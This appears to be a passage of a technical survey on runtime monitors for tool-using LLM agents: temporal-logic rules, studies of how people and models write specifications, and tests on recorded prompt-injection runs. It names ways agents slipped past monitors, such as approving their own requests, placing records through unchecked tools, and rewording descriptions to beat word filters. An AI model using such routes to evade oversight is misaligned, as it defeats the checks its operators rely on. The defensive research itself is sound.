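The researchers sent 93 of the bugs to developers, who confirmed or fixed 44 and rejected 12. They counted a wide range of problems as bugs. The most frequently reported, with 37 reports, was searching a list where a set would be faster. The 43% false-alarm rate applies to the cases the researchers chose to inspect and may differ for the thousands of others. At that rate, a gate that enforced such rules would often block an agent's harmless actions.

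### Separate monitors for place, order and content

Some rules for agents are hard to write in any one of these languages. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that plans medical evacuations for the military. Its rules concern where aircraft and patient records may go, which approvals must come first, and what free-text fields contain. The researchers run a separate monitor for each of these three aspects on the same events and combine the verdicts.

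#### Why location gets its own monitor

A patient record must stay within permitted computer systems. The agent can open channels between systems, and the record may travel through several of them, so checking only its current location isn't enough. The rule is that no chain of open channels may lead from the record to a forbidden system.

A first-order formula can describe chains of one or two channels from system *a* to system *b*:

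*channel(a, b) or there is a c such that (channel(a, c) and channel(c, b))*

A chain of three needs a longer formula, and so on. By a standard result in logic, every first-order formula for reachability fails on some sufficiently large network. Kekatos and colleagues use this to argue that no MFOTL formula can express the rule for networks of every size. MFOTL's temporal operators don't help, because they refer to other moments in the run and can't follow a chain of unlimited length at the current one.

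If an operator knows the largest possible number of systems, a long enough formula can cover every chain. The formula has to read the current channels at each step, because a list of routes compiled before the run becomes outdated as soon as the agent opens a new channel. This may work for small networks, so the mathematical result alone doesn't make a second monitor necessary. However, a graph search in ordinary code is shorter and works for networks of any size.

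Another solution is to extend the logic. The argument does not cover temporal logics with recursion, in which a definition may refer to itself. For example, *b* is reachable from *a* if there is a channel from *a* to *b*, or from *a* to some *c* from which *b* is reachable. In *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules*, Zingg, Krstić and colleagues add a recursive construct to MFOTL so that engineers can mix rules with temporal formulas.

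#### Merging the verdicts

Each monitor returns one of four verdicts, from best to worst: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. "Presumably" means the judgement came from a heuristic, such as a search for suspicious words in a cargo description. The combined verdict is the worst of the three monitors' verdicts. By default, the system blocks only definite violations and refers presumed ones to a person. A stricter policy blocks both.

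Taking the worst verdict works here because every rule concerns the past or the present, so later events can't change a verdict. A rule such as "the patient must eventually reach a hospital" would reintroduce the verdict "undecided". Kekatos and colleagues would then need to record that verdict separately from a heuristic's guess, which is a different kind of uncertainty.

Some rules apply only in certain places. An aircraft under a protective medical marking may lawfully cross the front line, but not with ammunition on board. Kekatos and colleagues treat the crossing as a guard, a condition that switches the rule on, and other monitors then check the aircraft's marking and cargo. If the location monitor reported every crossing as a violation, the system would block lawful flights. Adding a guard to a rule can only reduce the number of refusals.

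#### What the experiments found

Kekatos and colleagues tested the system on nine scripted attacks and nine harmless runs:

| Monitors in use | Attacks that succeeded (of 9) | Harmless runs blocked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| Any one of the three | 7 | 0 |
| Location and order | 5 | 0 |
| Order and content | 4 | 0 |
| Location and content | 3 | 0 |
| All three, default policy | 1 | 0 |
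| All three, strict policy | 0 | 0 |
| Check of each call in isolation | 6 | 3 |

The table exaggerates the value of combining monitors, because the location and order monitors rely on the content monitor to label confidential records. Without those labels, some of their rules have nothing to apply to. When the researchers supplied the labels by other means, the two monitors together missed three attacks instead of five. The researchers also designed the attacks to fit their own rules. The full system again made no errors in 400 further runs, but these were variations on the same kinds of attack, and an attacker may try something different. For example, rewording a cargo description could defeat the word search.

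The researchers' own Python code for all three monitors took about 5 microseconds per event on average. To check the temporal part, they ran MonPoly separately on recorded traces, and it reported violations at the same six points as their code. DejaVu found five of the six because the version they used does not support time limits, and the sixth violation was a missed deadline.

Blocking affected mission completion more than computing time. In 400 simulated missions, a scripted planner that didn't know the rules broke them in 77% of runs without monitoring and in none with it. Monitoring reduced the share of missions that delivered the patient's record from 100% to 85%. In the failed missions, no permitted destination was reachable, so delivering the record would have broken the rules.

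The most serious faults were outside the formulas. Three tools could place a record on a forbidden system without going through the location check, so an agent could avoid a blocked channel by copying the record directly. The agent could also satisfy the temporal rule by using the approval-granting tool to approve its own request. Kekatos and colleagues found these faults only after the rest of their evaluation was complete. They then added a test that tries every record-placing tool on a forbidden destination, and changed the events to include who issued each approval, so the agent's own approvals no longer count.

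## How well people and language models write and read specifications

Engineers who write a monitor's rule as a short formula usually expect the formula to be easier to get right than a program, and expect a reviewer to be able to see quickly whether it is correct. Researchers have tested these expectations on students, specialists and, more recently, language models.

### Writing and reading temporal logic

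Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

In the first round, 90 students on a logic course wrote questions for one another, and the researchers kept the questions that exposed the most misconceptions. Three later groups translated English sentences into LTL, translated formulas into English, and judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula. The settings were simple, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The translation tasks had these error rates:

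| Participants | English to LTL | LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

People made about twice as many errors when writing formulas as when reading them. Even the researchers, who all knew some LTL, got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong. These error rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary requirements, because the questions were chosen to be tricky. The 57 students were also told to check only the syntax of their formulas, not the meaning.

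The most common writing mistake was to leave out "always". Suppose the author of the approval rule writes

*remediate implies once approved*

This applies only to the first step, like the bare "emergency" in the traffic-light formula. An LTL monitor therefore permanently returns "satisfied" on the trace `diagnose`, `remediate` and misses the unapproved fix.

The same text is correct for a gate, so an engineer who has written gate rules could easily make this mistake when moving to a tool that expects complete LTL formulas.

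Readers often did the opposite and assumed an "always" that wasn't there. Four of the researchers and four of the 11 students did this with *Red implies next next next Red*, which constrains only the light's behaviour at the first and fourth steps. This is a problem for code review, because an author who forgets "always" and a reviewer who assumes it will agree on the same wrong reading of the formula.

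### A misreading of "until"

When translating into English, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 misread "until". Take the formula

*not remediate until approved*

The usual misreading is "no fix may come before an approval". The formula requires that too, but it also requires an approval to arrive at some point. Here are three complete runs:

| Run | Usual misreading | Actual formula |
|---|---|---|
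| `diagnose`, `remediate`, `end` | violated | violated |
| `diagnose`, `approved`, `remediate`, `end` | satisfied | satisfied |
| `diagnose`, `diagnose`, `end` | satisfied | **violated** |

The two readings give different results only on the third run. The agent ran some diagnostics and never needed an approval, but this violates the formula.

The effect of this mistake depends on the monitor. The three-valued monitor described earlier assumes that a run can always continue, so it never reports this violation. A tool that evaluates completed sessions would raise a false alarm for every session without an approval. The specification should have used "weak until", which doesn't require the approval to arrive.

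Some participants also wrongly thought that "Red until Green" requires the red light to go off when the green one comes on. They would reject a trace in which both lights are on at the second step, even though it satisfies the formula.

Operator names can also mislead people. The students' software originally called the "next" operator `after`, which some students misunderstood. Greenman and colleagues renamed it `next_state` for the last group, which seems to have helped.

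### Judging everything a specification allows

Reviewing a specification for safety is harder than checking one trace, because a safe specification must reject every unsafe trace. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell if a specification does this. They used signal temporal logic, which adds time intervals and numerical measurements, such as distances, to temporal logic.

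The 62 participants each judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed the starting positions and a specification for the blue team's movements. Participants had to choose one of three answers:

- Every plan that meets the specification wins the game for blue.
- Some plans that meet it let blue lose.
- No plan can meet it.

They received instructions and practice questions with feedback beforehand, and earned money for correct answers.

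On average, participants got 45% of the cases right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that let blue lose. A safety reviewer with the same tendency would miss the dangerous gaps in particular.

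Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the low scores. Siu and colleagues report that in an earlier study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students learning the specification language Z recognised symbols correctly 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time.

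Experience with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who knew the field well were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

The experiment may underestimate professional reviewers, who know their own system and can take more time. But Siu and colleagues also found the tendency to accept a specification when they reanalysed the data from *Little Tricky Logic*. Its participants were better at recognising a trace that satisfied a formula than one that didn't, even though they had all studied LTL and had to consider only one trace at a time.

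Siu and colleagues also looked for evidence for the common claim that people can easily interpret temporal logic. They found 25 papers that made the claim, and none had tested it on anyone other than its authors. They suggest changes such as showing reviewers example runs alongside a specification, or asking them to choose between several specifications instead of approving one.

### Writing the rules as code

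If formulas are this difficult, a familiar programming language might be a better choice. *Demystifying the Challenges of Formally Specifying API Properties for Runtime Verification* (Teixeira, Miranda and colleagues, 2021) introduces a small language called SIESTA to test this. SIESTA extends Java with a way to run a check before or after a chosen method call and a list of the earlier calls on each object. The researchers could express 92 of 99 existing rules for Java's standard library in it.

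After an hour of training, 14 students each wrote five specifications from the library's documentation. They had a week and could see one another's answers in a shared spreadsheet. Of the 70 specifications, 40% matched the instructors' version except for variable names, and 64% scored at least 9 out of 10.

A high score didn't always mean that the rule would work well in a monitor. A specification could get 9 points even if it forbade more than the documentation did, which would cause false alarms. Another student lost only 2% for a mistake in the rule that a program must not read from a stream after closing it. With shorter names, the check was

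```java
if (count(history, "close") == 1)
    Log.violation("Read after close");
```

This misses a stream that the program has closed twice. The paper's suggested correction is to replace `== 1` with `> 1`, but that is wrong too:

| Earlier calls to `close` | Correct verdict | `== 1` | `> 1` | `>= 1` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 1 | violation | violation | **allowed** | violation |
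| 2 | violation | **allowed** | violation | violation |

The suggested correction misses the most obvious case, in which a stream is closed once. The omission may be only a typing error, but it shows that even the language's designers can make small logical mistakes when the syntax is familiar.

The students then read specifications of the same rules in JavaMOP, the Java counterpart of PyMOP. Half found SIESTA easier to read and 21% found JavaMOP easier. The comparison was biased towards SIESTA, because the students had spent a week writing in it and the SIESTA specifications were their own.

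After reading a second version of each rule, 71% of the students agreed that their own specifications had missed some behaviour, and they changed 33 of the 70 specifications, mostly in minor ways.

Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to comparing formulas with code for the same requirements. But the students never wrote JavaMOP specifications, and the researchers asked for their opinions of the specifications without testing how accurately they read them. The 40% of exact matches in SIESTA also can't be fairly compared with the 53% of correct LTL formulas from the 57 students in *Little Tricky Logic*, because the requirements, the marking and the time allowed were all different. None of these studies had people write the same requirement in both styles and counted the mistakes in each.

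### Rules that don't match good practice

A specification can match its author's intent exactly and still be a poor rule. *How Good Are the Specs?* (Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, 2016) examined 182 rules that specialists had written from Java's documentation. The rules were state machines, regular expressions, temporal formulas and grammars. Earlier researchers had mostly used such rules to measure how fast monitors run, and had assumed the rules themselves were good.

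The researchers monitored the tests of 200 open-source projects and inspected 652 violations by hand. They judged 110 to be real bugs and 530 to be false alarms, and found 12 too hard to classify. False alarms made up 83% of the cases they could classify, compared with the 43% that Shen and colleagues later found for their Python rules. Only 11 of the 182 rules helped find any bugs.

Developers fixed or accepted 76 of the 95 bugs that Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues reported, according to their longer account, *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*. They also repeated the study on 18 larger projects and inspected all 742 violations, of which 86% were false alarms.

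One of the worst rules was also a standard example in research papers. It requires a program to call `hasNext()`, which checks whether a collection has another item, before calling `next()` to fetch it. Of 154 classified violations, 150 were false alarms. This code breaks the rule:

```java
if (!list.isEmpty()) {
    int first = list.iterator().next();
}
```

The code is safe because a list that isn't empty must have a first item. To avoid the false alarm, the rule would have to recognise other ways of checking that an item exists.

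By contrast, a rule about locking shared collections found 19 real bugs and raised only three false alarms. Both rules came from documentation, so their quality depended heavily on how well it covered what programmers can safely do. When Legunsen and colleagues asked why anyone would monitor another unreliable rule, a JavaMOP developer explained that people who write rules have to trade accuracy against simplicity. Declarative languages are attractive because their rules are short, but the rules may be short because they leave out legitimate exceptions.

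The team also tested 17 rules that a program had inferred from recorded runs. These did even worse, with 186 false alarms among 190 classified violations.

### Language models as authors

Language models can write specifications much faster than people, but someone still has to check whether they are right. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe agents and cite a benchmark on which language models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions.

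That benchmark, from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), tests translation into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The model reads a description of a task, such as rearranging blocks, and writes a file that lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. Planning software can then work out which actions lead from the starting situation to the goal.

The researchers' program marks an answer by converting it and a reference file into graphs that link objects to the facts about them. It adds any facts that the goal implies but doesn't include, then checks whether the two graphs are the same apart from the objects' names.

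GPT-4o had the lower figure, 24.8%. Of its files, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a problem that planning software could solve, so checking for these properties would miss most of the wrong files. For example, if a description asks for block 1 on top of block 2 and the model swaps them, the software will still produce a plan, but for the wrong tower.

The upper figure, 34.2%, comes from Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on this task. The range therefore covers two models from 2024, and it makes their understanding of the tasks look worse than it was. Models often declared types for objects, which is common in PDDL but not allowed in two of the benchmark's three domains. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored these declarations.

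Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, up to three attempts per task. After each failed attempt, it received feedback from a syntax checker, planning software and a second call to the model that acted as a critic. The researchers used tasks from *Planetarium* and from AutoPlanBench, a second benchmark with similar types of task:

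| Benchmark | Passed all checks | Same meaning as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| *Planetarium* | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| *Planetarium*, with one worked example | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| AutoPlanBench | 77.2% | 84.2% |
| AutoPlanBench, with one worked example | 75.0% | 71.4% |

The same model was right about a quarter of the time on *Planetarium* and more than four-fifths of the time on AutoPlanBench. One likely reason is that the AutoPlanBench descriptions come from templates that spell out the facts in the reference file, whereas some in *Planetarium* only summarise the task, for example by asking the model to turn each tower upside down. An accuracy figure for translation by language models therefore means little unless the reader knows how the tasks were described.

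Feedback helped more files pass the checks but did not reliably improve their meaning. On AutoPlanBench without a worked example, the share of files that passed rose from 65% to 77%, while the share with the right meaning stayed the same. On three other types of task, repair reduced the share that matched the reference from 67% to 57%. The critic agreed with a human judgement in only 13 of 24 cases. Rosa and colleagues found a similar gap with the newer models gpt-5.5 and opus-4.7, whose files often passed the checks but matched the reference less consistently.

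These results carry over only partly to monitors. The *Planetarium* files describe a start and a goal and contain no operators such as "until" or "once", so they don't test for the mistakes people make in LTL. Rosa and colleagues added tasks with durations and numbers. With one worked example, 73% of the files for these tasks passed the checks, but only 7% matched the reference. However, the matching test for these tasks could reject a file that described the task correctly in another way.

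Real users may also ask for things that the formal language can't express. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) describes a test set of 90 goals written by a company's employees, half of which PDDL can't express. More than half of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL. If a model always produces valid PDDL, it will translate some of these requests into a different goal from the one the user meant.

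### How mistakes come to light

People can run a monitor generated from a formula on examples, just as they can run code. A mistake in code sometimes causes a crash, whereas a formula with the wrong meaning only produces wrong verdicts, but the faulty check for closed streams wouldn't crash either.

To catch a mistake in either style, the author has to think of a trace that exposes it and know the correct verdict. A missing "always" is easy to catch, because `diagnose`, `remediate` is an obvious test of the approval rule. To find the error in `== 1`, the author has to try closing a stream twice. The problem with the `hasNext()` rule is harder still to anticipate, because it depends on how other people write their programs. Running that rule on real projects exposed the problem only because someone inspected the alarms.

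One clear advantage of formulas is that software can in principle determine whether any two LTL formulas mean the same thing and, if they don't, produce a trace on which they differ. Greenman and colleagues used this kind of automatic comparison to mark the students' formulas. No general method can do this for arbitrary Python or Java programs. Teixeira and colleagues had instructors compare the students' code with reference solutions.

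An engineer who asks a language model for a rule could use this by requesting several translations of the same requirement, having software compare them, and looking at a trace on which two disagree. For the two readings of "until", that trace might be a session with only diagnostics. The engineer can decide whether such a session is acceptable without knowing logic. However, if every translation contains the same mistake, the software will find no disagreement.

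## Tests of temporal logic on recorded behaviour of AI agents

A monitor needs only a trace of an agent's behaviour, so researchers can test a rule on recordings instead of running the agent again. They can check several versions of a rule against the same thousands of recorded runs, and any difference in the results must come from the rule. But a recording can't show what the agent would have done if a monitor had stopped it.

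In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos and colleagues applied this method to three public collections of runs. The largest comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents against prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in something the agent will read, such as an email. The other two are STAC, which has 483 attack chains and no harmless runs, and R-Judge, which has 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

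### From a tool call to a verdict

A program first sorts each tool call into a class by looking for words in the tool's name:

- `delete` or `cancel` makes the call destructive.
- `disable` or `unlock` means that it removes a protection.
- `send_money` or `transfer` means that it commits money.
- `send_email` or `upload` means that it exports information.
- `execute` or `configure` means that it operates a device or changes a setting.

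A call counts as an approval if its name contains a word such as `confirm` or `approve`. Calls that only look something up, such as those starting with `get_` or `read_`, produce no event, and neither do any remaining calls.

Here is what happens to a short banking run:

| Recorded call | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | none | – |
| `get_transactions` | none | – |
| `send_money` | `financial` | violated |

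The verdict comes from the formula

*for every run r, always (financial(r) implies once approved(r))*

Four more formulas of the same form cover the other classes. Because *r* identifies only the run, after one approval no later risky action in that run counts as a violation, whatever the approval was for.

An agent can even approve its own actions. In the STAC deletion case from the first section, the monitor missed an attack because it counted one of the agent's own calls, `confirm_for_deletion`, as approval.

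### What the general rules caught

The AgentDojo figures below are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with no other defence in place. Of 6,680 attacks on it, 1,931 succeeded.

| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | none in the collection |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

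R-Judge has the lowest detection rate because most of its unsafe records involve something the agent wrote, such as bad advice or private information, which a rule about the order of tool calls can't detect. Nearly all the chains the monitor missed in STAC end in an action outside the five classes, such as changing a calendar.

On AgentDojo, the five formulas did no temporal reasoning at all. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs contains an approval, so "once approved" is false at every step. "Financial implies false" means the same as "not financial", which reduces the formula to

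*always not financial*

A Python program could get the same verdicts by searching the tool names for forbidden words:

```python
if any(word in call.tool for word in RISKY_WORDS):
    print("violated")
```

(`RISKY_WORDS` is the combined list for the five classes, and the program would skip the lookup tools as before.)

A word list can't distinguish an attack from ordinary work that uses the same tools, and the results vary accordingly between AgentDojo's four settings:

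| Setting | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

Banking assistants move money in normal use as well as under attack, so a gate that enforced these rules would make the assistants useless. Kekatos and colleagues therefore recommend the rules only for choosing which runs a person should review.

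The monitor's first report came before the last harmful call in 52.4% of successful AgentDojo attacks, and at that call in another 17.7%. The first figure probably overstates how much warning an operator would get, because the formulas flag any risky type of action, so an early report may be about an action the user requested.

### A rule about who receives the money

Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs that both consist of `read_inbox`, `get_transactions` and `send_money`. In the harmless run, the agent pays a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history. In the other, it pays an account number that appears only in the text of an attacker's email. The difference is in the data, and a first-order formula can refer to it:

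*for every payee p, always (transfer(p) implies once known_payee(p))*

On GPT-4o's banking runs, they compared this with the general rule about financial actions, leaving out the other four rules:

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any financial action | 79.2% | 44.0% (11 of 25) |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |

Some of the lost detections may not matter, because a run counts as detected if the rule reports anything in it. For example, if an attacker has the agent change a password while the user pays a regular supplier, the run counts as detected when the general rule flags the supplier's payment, which is not part of the attack.

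With GPT-4o, the payee rule flagged five fewer harmless runs than the general rule, which is a better result than usual. Across 22 models, the payee rule lowered the share of harmless runs flagged for 20 models and left it unchanged for two, with a median reduction of 8 percentage points. It could not have raised the share, because it only flags transfers that the general rule also flags.

A similar rule for email requires the recipient to have appeared earlier in a directory entry or comparable field. It lowered the false-alarm rate on harmless workspace runs from 15.2% to 10.9%, but also lowered the detection rate from 42.5% to 39.2%.

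These gains shrink when the other general rules stay in force, because a harmless run may still break one of them. In the banking and workspace settings together, the full set of rules flagged 40.8% of harmless runs, and still flagged 32.4% after the two data-based rules replaced their general counterparts.

#### The same check in ordinary code

Kekatos and colleagues concede that a program with stored state could make the same check. It takes only a few lines:

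```python
known = set()
for event in trace:
    if event.kind == "known_payee":
        known.add(event.payee)
    elif event.kind == "transfer" and event.payee not in known:
        print("violated")
```

The paper favours the formula because it states the policy declaratively and a general engine can evaluate it without custom code for each application. The experiment supports using history and data in rules, but gives no evidence that a formula works better than this loop.

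Both versions also rely on the labelling function for the hardest part, deciding when a payee is "known". In the experiment, a search pattern checked earlier messages for the word "recipient" or "sender" followed by an account number. A monitor is only as reliable as its trace, and *SoK* notes that even a sound monitor misses any failure that the trace omits.

### Mistakes in the word lists

Kekatos and colleagues finalized their word lists before measuring any results, then found two mistakes. The approval word `ack`, short for "acknowledge", also matched `invite_user_to_slack`, because "slack" ends in "ack". That tool and a similar one produced 595 false approvals, each of which made every later risky action in its run count as approved. The other mistake was to treat lookups as actions or approvals. For example, `get_scheduled_transactions` counted as a financial action because its name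 contains "transaction".

Correcting the two mistakes in the lists, which no change to the formulas could have fixed, raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of harmless runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%. In the Slack setting, the first correction alone raised detection from 40.3% to 63.9%.

The researchers also labelled 54 tools by hand without looking at the detection results. The corrected word lists classified 47 of them correctly (87.0%).

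### Why the recordings contain no approvals

The formulas could have checked more if users had approved some actions. AgentDojo doesn't allow this because the user sends only one message, at the start of each run. The agent then works alone, so nobody can respond to an action it proposes.

Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 conversations from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, to check whether approvals are simply hard to find in recordings. Under the test's policy, the agent must get the user's confirmation before changing anything.

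| Collection | User messages per run (mean) | Runs with permission before the critical action |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1.00 | 0% |
| STAC | 2.61 | 0.6% |
| τ-bench | 7.08 | 52.5% |

For AgentDojo and STAC, the critical action is the harmful one, and for τ-bench it is a change to stored data. The approval rule would therefore have actions to check on τ-bench, but τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many the rule catches. Kekatos and colleagues recommend combining τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels.

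They also propose that every event should record twelve fields:

| What the fields describe | Fields |
|---|---|
| The action | tool, action, object, recipient |
| Who acted, and when | actor, timestamp, session |
| Permission | approval identifier |
| Origin of the data | source, trust domain |
| Effect | state before, state after |

The collections record the tool and the action, and sometimes the object or the recipient. None has real timestamps, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits. One rule allows an export only if the user consented within the past 24 hours. With consent at hour 0, MonPoly accepted an export at hour 12 and reported a violation for the same export at hour 48. This confirms that MFOTL can express the rule, but logs the researchers wrote themselves can't show how often agents break it.

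An operator who wants such rules should check the agent's logs for these fields before choosing a specification language. Adding fields won't help if the agent never pauses for an answer, because the approval field will always be empty.

### A language model as the labelling function

Word lists work on tool names but not on free text. One of the rules that Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use as examples is that a customer-service agent must greet the customer warmly. Nobody could list every warm greeting in advance. Their method, Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance (TRAC), asks a language model to recognise such facts and leaves their order to an LTL formula:

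1. The agent receives an input and produces an output.
2. The labeller reads the exchange so far and lists the facts that hold at this step.
3. Formula progression, the rewriting method described earlier, updates the rule with these facts and gives a verdict.

TRAC also saves each step at which the formula changed, so a person can see how the run led to the verdict. *MENTOR* (2026) describes another system in which a language model supplies the facts for LTL formulas at runtime. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), the researchers labelled the events by hand and checked six safety rules on recorded runs.

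One of Alamdari and colleagues' rules for a cooking game is that an agent that takes an item must examine it at the next step. Leaving out which item it is, the formula is *always (take implies next examine)*. Suppose the agent takes a carrot and immediately cooks it:

| Step | Action | What remains, with correct labels | What remains, if the labeller misses "take" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | takes the carrot | examine, and the rule | the rule |
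| 2 | cooks the carrot | false (violated) | the rule |

A single missed label hides the violation. If the agent does examine the carrot but the labeller misses that step, the monitor raises a false alarm.

#### What the soundness proof covers

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's definite verdicts are correct if every label is correct.

*Proof.* Progression has the property that a trace satisfies a formula exactly when the rest of the trace, after the first step, satisfies the rewritten formula. Applying this at each step, the whole trace satisfies the original rule exactly when the remaining trace satisfies the formula that is left. If that formula is "false", no continuation can satisfy the rule. If it is "true", every continuation does. ∎

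The result doesn't guarantee that TRAC reaches a verdict as early as possible, because simplifiers can be imperfect, as explained earlier. It also covers only the basic algorithm, which stops being useful after one violation because its verdict never changes again. To count repeated violations in their experiments, Alamdari and colleagues used a version that restores the original formula after every "violated" or "satisfied" verdict.

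Restoring the formula can change what a rule means. The approval rule without past-time operators is

*(not remediate until approved) or always not remediate*

| Step | Event | Basic version | Version with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `diagnose` | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | `approved` | satisfied | satisfied, then starts again |
| 3 | `remediate` | satisfied | **violated** |

The agent had approval, but the reset erased it. This doesn't happen if the labeller keeps "approved" true after step 2. An engineer who uses resets therefore has to choose labels and formulas that account for them.

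### Comparison with language models as judges

Many developers would skip the formula and ask a language model to read the whole log and find the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with this approach in three simulated environments:

- In Trucks, an agent delivers 20 packages under 27 rules, such as "package 2 should be delivered before package 1".
- In TextWorld, it prepares a meal under four rules.
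- In ScienceWorld, it carries out a task with a thermometer under five rules.

Several language models produced the logs after being told to follow the rules. The judges received the rules in English and had to say which actions broke which rules. Some judges also saw examples of compliance and violation, and some of those judges also received a list of the facts that were true at each step. The researchers scored every method over 40 runs with F1, which combines the share of reported cases that are correct with the share of real cases that are reported.

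TRAC scored highest in all three environments, and even small labelling models matched or beat the largest judges. Giving judges the correct facts did not reliably improve their scores. This result matters most for the argument for temporal logic, because it shows that judges made mistakes about the rules even when they were told what had happened.

The scoring favours TRAC. The correct answers came from the monitor TRAC uses, with labels from code instead of a language model, so TRAC with perfect labels would get a perfect score by definition. If a formula or a reset misrepresented the English rule, a judge that read the English correctly would lose points.

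*FormalJudge* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a different kind of formal check, in which language models break a requirement into small constraints and a solver determines whether the agent met them. Across tests of seven agent models, this method improved on language-model judges by an average of 16.6%.

#### How accurate the labellers were

| Labeller | Trucks | TextWorld | ScienceWorld |
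|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

In Trucks, models of every size were wrong about a fifth of the time. Some facts there, such as whether a storage area is free, depend on earlier actions, which may explain why stronger models did no better.

Small error rates add up over a long run. If a verdict depends on 20 labels and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 67%. If each label has a 78% chance, it is below 1%. TRAC did much better in Trucks than this calculation suggests, presumably because many wrong labels don't affect the verdict. Some rules are more sensitive to wrong labels, including any that forbid an action outright, because a single label that wrongly reports the action causes a false alarm.

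### Longer traces and more rules

In a second set of experiments, Alamdari and colleagues tested language models only on the order of events. They generated random traces with steps that need almost no interpretation, such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", and asked the models whether each trace satisfied a rule. Half of the traces did, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

The simple rule was *eventually (A and next eventually B)*, where A and B are observations such as "a deer". The complex rule allowed 16 alternative sequences of observations, arranged as a branching tree. The researchers made the task harder in three ways:

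| What increased | Range | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the relevant events | 1 to 1,000 steps | smaller models began to fail at about 10 steps | the strongest models failed more often too |
| Number of rules to check at once | 1 to 20 | smaller models became less accurate | the strongest models did too |
| Number of objects described at each step | from one upwards | smaller models became less accurate | the strongest models did too |

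They didn't run TRAC on these traces, because it makes no mistakes here if the labels are correct.

In the first test, the traces became longer as the distance grew, so length alone could explain some of the decline. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) separates two similar effects, those of proof length and text length. It tests eight frontier models on whether a statement follows from a list of rules. Accuracy fell towards chance when the proof needed more than ten steps, and longer proofs and longer texts independently reduced accuracy. The task involved deduction rather than the order of events, but the results suggest that newer models still struggle to follow long chains without outside help.

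The judges in Alamdari and colleagues' tests had no tools. A model that could run code might check the simple rule with a short loop that looks for A and then for B. The results are therefore evidence against judging a long trace by reading it, but they don't show that the rule has to be a formula. Alamdari and colleagues leave to future work monitors that a language model writes as code.

#### Different wordings of the same rule

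Alamdari and colleagues also gave models seven rules in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the formula attached. No version reliably improved accuracy. Siu and colleagues found that people's accuracy didn't depend on the format either.

One of the informal versions, "whenever a square appears, a fox should not appear until a circle appears", has the same wording problem that misled the students in *Little Tricky Logic*. A model that read it in the usual way would approve a trace with a square, no fox and no circle. That answer would be wrong under the formula, because the ordinary "until" requires a circle to appear eventually. The precise version states this requirement.

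### Predicting a violation before it happens

TRAC can also estimate whether an agent is about to break a rule. Before each action, the monitor has the agent's model generate several possible continuations and checks the next three steps of each against the formula. If violations are common enough among them, the system intervenes in one of three ways:

- It generates five candidate actions and chooses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
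- It adds the part of the rule that is still unmet to the agent's prompt, with an instruction to comply.
- It replaces the action with one from a copy of the model that has instructions to obey the rules and no other task.

Alamdari and colleagues tested these interventions on live agents in the same three environments, with 40 runs for each method. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. But the best result out of three interventions will look good partly by chance, and an operator would have to find out which one suits a particular agent.

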